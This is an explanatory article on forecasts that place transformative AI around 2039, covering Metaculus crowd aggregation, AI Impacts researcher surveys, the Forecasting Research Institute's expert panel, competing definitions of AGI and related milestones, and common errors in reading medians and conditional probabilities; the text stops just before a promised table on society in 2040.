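# Will AI transform society around 2039? The forecasts that point to the late 2030s

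## What the forecasts predict and how to read them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. For about a decade, researchers, philanthropists, economists and amateur forecasters have tried to estimate when it will arrive. Their estimates, called timelines, lie decades apart. Some forecasters expect the decisive step in 2027, while surveyed AI researchers have put the automation of every occupation in the 2110s. A group of forecasts falls between these dates, near 2039. The clearest is from Metaculus, a website where volunteers assign probabilities to future events and are scored for accuracy. The crowd's middle estimate on its question *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) has stood at November 2039.

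The forecasters disagree about AI, but probably less than their dates suggest. The dates often refer to different events, and a single year is a poor summary of a forecast that spreads over a century.

### Four events behind one date

A date for "powerful AI" may refer to when AI can do AI research, when it can do all intellectual work, when it can do all work (including physical work), or when it has changed society or the economy. These milestones will probably come in roughly that order, because AI research is only one kind of intellectual work, intellectual work is only one kind of work, and firms need time to adopt new technology. But the order isn't guaranteed, and nobody knows how much time will separate them.

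*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when products and workflows use it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

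The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to date the automation of AI research. Its milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. The group also tracks an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters care about these milestones because of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. The other events could follow within a few years if the loop runs fast, but if it runs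 slowly, a SAR could arrive in 2027 and the economy could still look familiar in 2035. In either case, a SAR would arrive inside a laboratory, so people outside might not notice at the time.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, so each forecaster chooses one. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead used the psychology of human intelligence to divide it into ten abilities. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57%.

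The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI unusually precisely, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast date depends on each of these thresholds. AGI would come earlier without the cost limit, and later, perhaps much later, if the threshold were 99% of tasks.

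High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also includes physical work. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, defines it as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about full automation of labour, the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions are about what is feasible, not what employers have adopted, and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet the researchers' middle estimates in 2023 were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a gap the definitions don't easily explain. Some older sources use "HLMI" for something easier, AI that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

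Transformative AI differs from all of these because the term names an effect and leaves the abilities open. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He conceded that it left a great deal to judgement and added a more concrete version, which AI could meet in any of these ways:

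- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky meant the term "transformative AI" to be broader than AGI or HLMI. A system that only read papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough, so transformative AI could come before AGI.

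Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this is. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it, in part because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, so neither electrification nor the computer would count as transformative by that standard.

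Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, built a forecasting model around the computing power of the human brain and needed a numerical target. World output grew about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Cotra defines transformative AI, in a passage quoted by the Metaculus user nostramus, as software that causes another tenfold acceleration, from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Cotra said that the world economy now doubles about every 25 years. At 20% a year, it would double in less than four.

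The definition requires only that the software would accelerate growth if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Cotra's date is therefore for when the capability exists. If firms took ten years to adopt the software, transformative AI in this sense would exist for ten years before the growth statistics showed it.

Growth and transformation can also occur separately. If AI ran the world's surveillance and armies while the economy grew at 3%, it could meet Karnofsky's definition but would fail Cotra's. Not everyone expects human-level AI to bring explosive growth, either. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* gave a 60% chance of at least one year of 30% growth within 15 years of its development.

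| Forecast | Milestone | Event it dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do AI research |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI, by the 90th-percentile test | AI can do all intellectual work |
| AI Impacts surveys | HLMI | AI can do all work, task by task |
| AI Impacts surveys | Full automation of labour | AI can do all work, job by job |
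| Cotra's model | Tenfold faster growth, given full use | A changed economy |
| Metaculus crowd | Transformative AI | A changed society |

Careful writers sometimes merge these events on purpose. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* puts a survey about human-level AI, Cotra's model and projections of economic growth above 30% a year into one table, and says in a footnote that using a single set of probabilities simplifies matters. That is reasonable if one capability leads quickly to the rest, but forecasters dispute whether it would. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls both AGI and transformative AI bad targets for forecasts, mostly because they are vague or miss what people care about. It suggests asking about specific capabilities, impacts or the conditions for a catastrophe.

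### Medians, quartiles and the most likely year

A proper forecast assigns some probability to every year, usually as a cumulative curve that shows the chance that the event has happened by each year. Survey analysts build these curves from very few points. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Respondents are given either the years or the probabilities and fill in the other. The analyst then fits a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combines the distributions.

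An invented forecast, made at the end of 2026, might have quartiles of 2030, 2039 and 2060. The Metaculus crowd's forecast has nearly this shape. If each date means the start of that year, the forecaster gives a 25% chance that the event happens before 2030, a 50% chance before 2039 (the median) and a 75% chance before 2060. The remaining 25% is the chance that it happens later or never.

The chance of any single year follows from dividing each quarter of the probability by the years it covers:

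| Period | Chance | Years | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 25% | 3 | 8.3% |
| 2030–2038 | 25% | 9 | 2.8% |
| 2039–2059 | 25% | 21 | 1.2% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 25% | no limit | very low |

The most likely single year falls before 2030, about a decade before the median, unless the forecaster has a reason to concentrate probability in a later year. The year 2039 gets perhaps 2%, and the ten years from 2035 to 2044 get under 20% in total. Someone who hears "transformative AI in 2039" and plans for a decade without major change has misread this forecast, because it gives transformative AI the same chance of arriving in the next three years as in the nine after them.

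The AI Futures Project has had this problem. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027, but by then project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still his modal prediction, the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. When the group published later dates at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* presented them as a delay to a "doom timeline". Some of the delay was real, but Kokotajlo, whom the article quotes, pointed out that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start.

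A forecast's median also moves later as time passes without the event, even without other news. If the event in the invented forecast has not happened by 2030, the forecaster has to discard the 25% of the probability that lay before 2030 and scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. The new median is the date by which the old forecast gave the event a 62.5% chance of happening. That date is in the late 2040s, so three years without the event have made the median nearly a decade later.

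### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Many published dates hold only if something else is true, and the condition tends to drop out when people repeat the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a good case. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The dates came after that: *given* that it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the plain chance of AGI by 2050 one has to multiply, 0.8 × 0.5, which gives 40%. The plain chance reaches 50% only in the second half of the 2050s. (The calculation is rough, since it combines the medians of two sets of answers and ignores how each expert paired them.)

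The year 2039 means different things in the two forecasts. It is an early date for the Institute's experts, whose forecast implies about a 20% chance of transformative AI by then once the condition is removed. In the Metaculus forecast, 2039 is the median, which already accounts for the chance that transformative AI comes after 2100.

The other common condition is that people don't deliberately slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose someone puts 60% on 2027 under that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule 2027 out. Their overall probability for 2027 is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, which moves their median past 2027 even though their view of the technology hasn't changed. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance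 of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and notes that timelines lengthen if laboratories or governments choose to slow down. Surveyed researchers gave their dates on the assumption that science continues undisrupted.

### AI in December 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks step by step with little supervision, now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not dependably. In May 2026 METR, which measures AI abilities, found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks of about three hours. That result was already within the range that the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected for the end of the year. AI has also solved major open problems in mathematics. Gains on ordinary office work look steadier. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers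 judge AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from real occupations. The success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, models will do most such tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. The measured effects on the economy are still small, far short of a tenfold acceleration in growth.

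## The crowd forecast that gives 2039

Will Aldred and Matthew Barnett opened the question *When will we have transformative AI?* on Metaculus on 8 November 2023. Forecasters can answer it until 2050, and Metaculus plans to settle the answer in 2100. Only 169 people had made a forecast by 26 February 2026, when Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, saved a copy of the page. Their median forecast was May 2040.

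Other copies have medians between 2037 and 2042. Web archives can hold on to old numbers, so the date of a copy doesn't reliably date the reading. The number of forecasters is a better guide to the order:

| Forecasters | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | August 2029 | June 2037 | May 2059 | 11.1% |
| 156 | February 2030 | February 2039 | May 2058 | 10.4% |
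| 161 | June 2030 | November 2039 | January 2060 | 11.7% |
| 163 (copy of October 2025) | April 2031 | May 2042 | January 2069 | – |
| 169 (copy of February 2026) | – | May 2040 | – | – |

The median date has varied by five years, while the number of forecasters grew by 14. The early end of the forecast has been steadier, with the first quartile always between August 2029 and April 2031. Metaculus forecasters have consistently put the chance of a date after 2100, or never, between 10% and 12%.

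People usually cite only the forecast's title and year, without its resolution criteria (the conditions under which Metaculus would rule that the event has happened). Longterm Wiki describes the event as AI that speeds up science and technology so much that decades of progress take years, but that is the wiki's paraphrase, not the criteria themselves. It is safest to read the date as the crowd's answer to the title, with each forecaster using their own idea of what "transformative" means.

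### How 160 curves become one date

Metaculus combines the forecasts in four steps.

1. Each forecaster uses sliders to draw a probability curve over future dates. The curve can have up to five humps of different sizes, so someone can put one hump around 2030 and a broader one around 2070. Forecasters can also leave some probability beyond 2100.
2. Metaculus keeps only the latest curve from each person and drops any that people have withdrawn. It leaves out bots by default.
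3. It numbers the remaining curves from oldest (n = 1) to newest and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more.
4. It averages the curves using these weights, then reads the median and quartiles off the average curve.

Newer forecasts get much more weight than older ones. With 161 standing forecasts, the newest has about 4% of the total weight, the newest 16 together have half, and the oldest 80 together have less than 2%. By the usual statistical measure, the weighted average is about as noisy as an equally weighted average of 45 forecasts.

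That is a sensible way to stop old opinions from dominating, but the weights depend on the order of the forecasts and ignore their age. If nobody added or updated a forecast for a year, the newest 16 would still have half the weight despite being at least a year old. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it. This question is open for 26 years, so a forecast can stand for about two and a half years. A forecast made in the opening week and never updated could have counted until the middle of 2026.

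One person can also move the date a long way. The median on Metaculus was June 2037 with 155 forecasters and February 2039 with 156. The newcomer could have caused this shift by having about 4% of the weight and putting nearly all of their probability between 2040 and 2058. The new median would then fall where the old curve had reached about 52%, one to two years later. The other changes in the table also fit this explanation: the first quartile moved later, the third moved earlier, and the share after 2100 fell. This is a guess, because existing forecasters may have revised their curves at the same time, but a 20-month difference between two readings needn't reflect any news about AI.

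The median can also be a date that nobody in the crowd thinks likely. If half the weight belonged to people who expect transformative AI around 2030 and half to people who expect it around 2060, the median would fall in between, in years that both groups consider improbable. In the Metaculus forecast with a median of November 2039, the quartiles are June 2030 and January 2060. That spread could come from two confident groups or from 161 people who are each very unsure.

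The forecasts also aren't independent. Metaculus hides the crowd's answer when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest, but people who forecast later can see it before they submit their own.

### Why nobody has a score yet

People have reason to trust Metaculus because of its record. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, events that the crowd gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the crowd's forecasts beat 99.5% of entrants in one large tournament in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. This is good evidence that averaging many forecasts works. But the record only covers questions that have already resolved, and Metaculus is only about a decade old, so the record can't include forecasts made 15 or 30 years ahead.

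Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the score for a question about a date is based on the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's curve at the date when the event happened. Forecasters do best on average by drawing a curve that matches their beliefs. But their forecasts can't be scored until transformative AI arrives or, if it doesn't, until 2100. The crowd's forecast gives a 50% chance that nobody will be scored before November 2039 and a 25% chance that nobody will be scored before 2060.

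Forecasters wouldn't gain much from an early arrival either. Metaculus averages scores from the question's opening to its scheduled close in 2050, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. Otherwise people could raise their scores by predicting an early arrival at first and changing their forecasts later. If transformative AI arrived in January 2030, someone who had predicted that month since the first day would keep less than a quarter of the score. So forecasters have little to gain from careful work on this question beyond the satisfaction of getting it right, and they get no feedback before it resolves.

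### The AGI question and its fine print

The site's main question about AGI is older and has more than ten times as many forecasters. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of the first publicly announced AI system that can do four things:

- hold up in a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine
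- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given a suitable robot body
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each

A single system has to do all of this, not a bundle of specialised programs. An older wording, still used in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required at least 75% in every exam subject. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of Anthony and two AI experts.

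In 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus reached November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. About 1,900 people had made forecasts. Both quartiles are much closer to the median than on the transformative AI question, and the larger crowd makes it harder for a few people to move the date, but the four tests could still be a poor measure of AGI.

All four are short tasks. A system could pass them and still be unable to run a project for a month, which would leave most office jobs to people. AI could also do all office work without passing them, because the company that built it might have no interest in robots that build model cars or in a chatbot that convincingly pretends to be human. Today's chatbots often reveal that they are AI by refusing requests that a person would handle differently.

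Critics have complained for years that many forecasters go by the title and ignore these details, though nobody knows how many do. November 2030 is largely a forecast about robotics and an elaborate Turing test if most forecasters read the details, and otherwise a forecast of AGI under about 1,900 personal definitions. The problem is probably worse for transformative AI, because the title is vaguer and people disagree more about what it means.

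### From AGI to explosive growth

In another Metaculus question, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* by nostramus, forecasters estimate how many years will pass between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any earlier year. That 25% is the middle of the range in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The median forecast has recently been 3.35 years and has been as high as 4.16. If AGI arrives in November 2030, three or four more years give a date in 2034.

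Forecasters who predict the date of explosive growth directly put it much later. In Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), the median forecast of 114 forecasters was January 2055 for the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%. By February 2026, the median was October 2059. The direct and indirect forecasts of explosive growth are therefore more than 20 years apart.

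The readings come from different months, but that explains little of the gap. Copies from the same few days show the same pattern. The AGI date for February comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* page:

| Forecast | Late October 2025 | 26 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | June 2033 | April 2033 |
| Years from AGI to 25% growth | 3.36 | 4.07 |
| Sum of these two medians | October 2036 | May 2037 |
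| Transformative AI | May 2042 | May 2040 |
| Output 30% above its previous peak | January 2055 | October 2059 |

Adding medians is itself a common mistake. Both distributions have long late tails, and a long wait at either stage makes the total late, so the median of the sum is later than the sum of the medians. For the latest AGI forecast, smooth curves fitted to the published quartiles give a median of about 2038 for 25% growth, instead of 2034. This estimate treats the two waits as independent and is accurate to within a couple of years at best. It is close to the forecasts for transformative AI but still well before the 2050s.

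Most of what remains probably comes from the chance that explosive growth never follows. Someone who expects AGI to have modest economic effects has no natural way to answer "how many years" except by putting probability beyond the top of the range. The October quartiles imply a 75% chance of 25% growth within about 14 years of AGI. But when asked whether 30% growth will happen at all within 15 years of human-level AI, Metaculus forecasters give it a 58% chance.

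This lower figure fits the direct growth forecast well. The AGI crowd gives a 75% chance of AGI by October 2036. Multiplying by 58% gives about a 43% chance that AGI arrives by then and growth reaches 30% by late 2051. AGI arriving later would add a little to that, so a median in the 2050s is about what one would expect. Forecasters also give a 43% chance that world output will double within some four-year period before 2050, which requires growth of about 19% a year. So a person could consistently expect AGI around 2030 and still think explosive growth before 2050 is less likely than not.

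The median Metaculus forecast for growth five years after AGI is 7.41%, from 35 forecasters, which looks like another contradiction because it is far below 25%. But if the figure is an average over those five years, four years at 3.4% and one at 25% would produce it. The same set of questions includes a forecast that 39.7% of the US population of working age or older will have jobs five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Only 28 people answered, but such a fall in employment would change society enormously, whatever happens to growth. This is one reason a date near 2040 for transformative AI can be consistent with a date in the 2050s for 30% growth.

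Other forecasts on the site do conflict. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that world output will not exceed its previous peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. In late 2024, 37 forecasters in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gave Caplan an 84.4% chance of winning, which implies a chance of under 16% for such a jump. The crowd on the direct growth question gave essentially the same event a 25% chance by December 2035, which probably implies about a third by 2043.

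The disagreement is larger over the century as a whole. In Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, the median forecast from 52 people is 11.3% for the best single year before 2100, and the third quartile is 28.9%. They give less than a 25% chance to 30% growth at any time this century, while the other crowd gives it 50% by the 2050s. Different definitions can't explain that gap. Either different people answered the two questions, or the same people didn't check their answers against each other. When crowds of 50 to 170 people differ this much about nearly the same event, a difference of a few years between two of their medians means very little.

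The AGI forecast has also moved since the last same-day comparison. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* page records a fall from April 2033 in late February to September 2032 by mid-March. Later in 2026, the forecast fell to November 2030. In October 2025, the median for transformative AI was about nine years after the median for AGI, and in February 2026 it was about seven years after. If the gap is still seven to nine years, the crowd's date for transformative AI would now be between late 2037 and late 2039.

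## What surveys of researchers and forecasters say

Unlike Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI research. It asked them nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, has moved from 2061 to 2042.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI median | Years away | Full automation of labour, median |
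|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Grace gave the first two HLMI dates in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and changed the 2022 survey's date to 2060 after small corrections to their code. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026. Its figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

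The expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years over eight years. The biggest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In both surveys, respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Grace and colleagues found that the average date for these tasks moved by only one year, and the dates for eleven of them moved later. Yet the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. If researchers worked out the distant dates from the steps in between, the changes would probably be closer in size. The distant dates seem more likely to reflect a general feeling about how fast the field is moving.

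The 2042 date is also two years old. In 2023, respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it has since solved some. A new survey would probably give an earlier date again.

The researchers' 2042 date is for HLMI, which is a capability, rather than for a changed society. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Researchers gave the same two answers in 2016 and 2022. If HLMI arrived in 2042, that would mean a 20% chance of such a speedup by 2044 and an 80% chance by 2072.

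### Who replies

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked for the email address of everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Earlier surveys covered only two of the conferences. It found 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (about 10%). It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

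A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists several precautions against this, including a $50 reward for respondents and a 2023 invitation that described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI. Only about 10% of those who replied reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

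A more serious gap is probably the shortage of researchers from frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. These companies publish less and less at the conferences, so fewer of their researchers are invited. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the people at frontier laboratories. A survey with more laboratory staff would presumably produce earlier dates. But Sarma and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, which no survey of AI researchers can correct by getting more replies, because people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to go into AI research.

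### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts turns the replies into a date in four steps.

1. It splits the respondents at random. Half of them see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and fill in how many years it will take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half see periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, and fill in the probabilities.
2. It fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that climbs from 0% towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that control its shape.
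3. For each future year, it averages the heights of all the curves, with equal weight for the two halves of the sample.
4. It takes the median to be the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three given points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gives 99.98%. This seriously distorts that person's view, but most of the fits are acceptable, and curves that match all three points exactly produce almost the same average.

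The averaging matters more. Suppose one researcher is sure machines will be able to do every job by 2040, and another is sure they never will. Their average curve jumps to 50% in 2040 and stays there forever. Adamczewski found something similar in the 2023 respondents' curves for full automation of labour, whose values for 2080 and 2100 formed one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average curve passes 50% around 2110 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. A large group of researchers are confident of full automation much earlier, but the rest hold the average down, so 2843 shouldn't be read as the date by which researchers are fairly confident it will happen.

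Respondents are less sharply divided about HLMI, but they still disagree a great deal. Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, the bottom 15% said 4% or less and the top 15% said 75% or more. They don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked respondents how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

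### How the wording changes the date

Because AI Impacts assigns the two formats at random, it can compare answers from similar groups of people to different versions of a question. The median answers in 2023, which come from Adamczewski, were:

| Milestone | People who filled in years | People who filled in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 50% chance within 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |
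| Machines can do every occupation (full automation) | 50% chance within 70 years | 10% chance within 50 years |

For HLMI, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among respondents asked for years, and after 34 years (2057) among those asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. The format of the question therefore moves the date by 17 years, almost as much as developments in AI moved it between the 2016 and 2024 surveys.

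Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that someone asked for the probability within the next ten years can answer 0%, while someone asked when the probability will reach 10% has to name a year. The median answer to the second question was only five years away.

The choice between tasks and occupations makes an even larger difference. In the latest survey, the median for full automation of labour was 2098, which is 56 years after HLMI. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and more than a century in 2022. It shouldn't exist at all if an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't explain it, but they offer some possibilities:

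- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before they dated full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go.
- Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have dated the point when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

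Much of the gap is probably due to respondents thinking about hard cases. The occupations they most often named as among the last to go were in computing and mathematics, which are close to AI researchers' own work. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do their own job by 2043. But the median chance that AI could do *every task* by the same year was 30%. These answers contradict each other, because "every task" includes AI research.

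In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi wonders what respondents think the years between the two dates will look like. Their forecasts imply that for two human generations, AI would do AI research and everything else better and more cheaply than people, yet still couldn't take over some occupations. Zvi suspects that respondents didn't think about it very hard. 80,000 Hours suggests a more charitable reading, in which people keep a few jobs, such as priest, because others want a human to do them, but the survey told respondents to ignore that kind of advantage.

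Adamczewski treats the two milestones as versions of the same question and combines them, partly because readers choose the date they like. Among the academic works Adamczewski checked, seven cited at least one of the survey's two dates; six of these gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Weighting the milestones equally and using the median respondent's curve instead of the average curve, Adamczewski gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103 from the 2023 answers.

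The complaint is fair, but 2073 isn't obviously a better estimate. If people give contradictory answers, combining them doesn't show what those people would say after noticing the contradiction. They might move their forecast for full automation up to the 2040s, or decide they had been too quick to say machines could do "every task". Surveying a thousand more people wouldn't settle this, so the 2042 date deserves less weight than the size of the survey suggests.

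### The expert panel's forecast of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute words its questions more precisely. Every month, it gives a new survey to the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes them as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

The panel's AGI dates, which use the 90th-percentile test, come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. (A footnote to the Institute's post describes the test differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. That sounds harder.)

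The panel's dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. For a single forecaster with exactly these beliefs, the overall chances are:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the year is about halfway between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but their conditional median was 2047. A superforecaster who held both beliefs would put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 40%.

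The panel's real median could be different, because multiplying two group medians doesn't always give the median of the individual products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 100%. They put the chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes before 2100, at 10%, 25% and 60%, but not necessarily in that order. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. If the experts' second estimates are 25%, 10% and 60% respectively, their overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 12.5%, 8% and 60%, with a median of 12.5%. If their second estimates are instead 60%, 10% and 25%, the overall chances are 30%, 8% and 25%, with a median of 25%.

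Multiplying gives the right answer when the experts most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That is probably roughly true, so 20% by 2039 is a reasonable estimate for the panel.

### Forecasting a vote

The Institute asks panelists for the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree in a vote that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen. This is a practical way to settle a question that has no agreed test, but the forecast date then includes the time it takes to convince the panel. A system might meet every part of the definition in 2038 and not get a majority until 2041, because somebody first has to check it against hundreds of occupations. The panel could also be too easily impressed and vote that AGI exists before it does.

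An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute about this. In November 2025, *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The post gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, in which AI is useful but not transformative.

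The Institute had asked the panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most closely matched each scenario, not to give the probability of each scenario. A commenter objected that these shares can't be converted into probabilities. Someone could be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and therefore certain that most of the panel won't. The rapid scenario could also be the closest match of the three without most of it having happened.

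The critics were right, and the Institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this problem, because it asks for the probability that a majority will reach a particular verdict about AGI. The 80% is therefore a probability, but of that verdict rather than of AGI itself.

### The panel's view of society in 2040

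LEAP has also asked about AI's effect on society, which is closer to the meaning of "transformative AI" than any test of skill. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their broad effect on society. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 for the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 for the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

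The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average probabilities for the level that AI will have reached in 2040:

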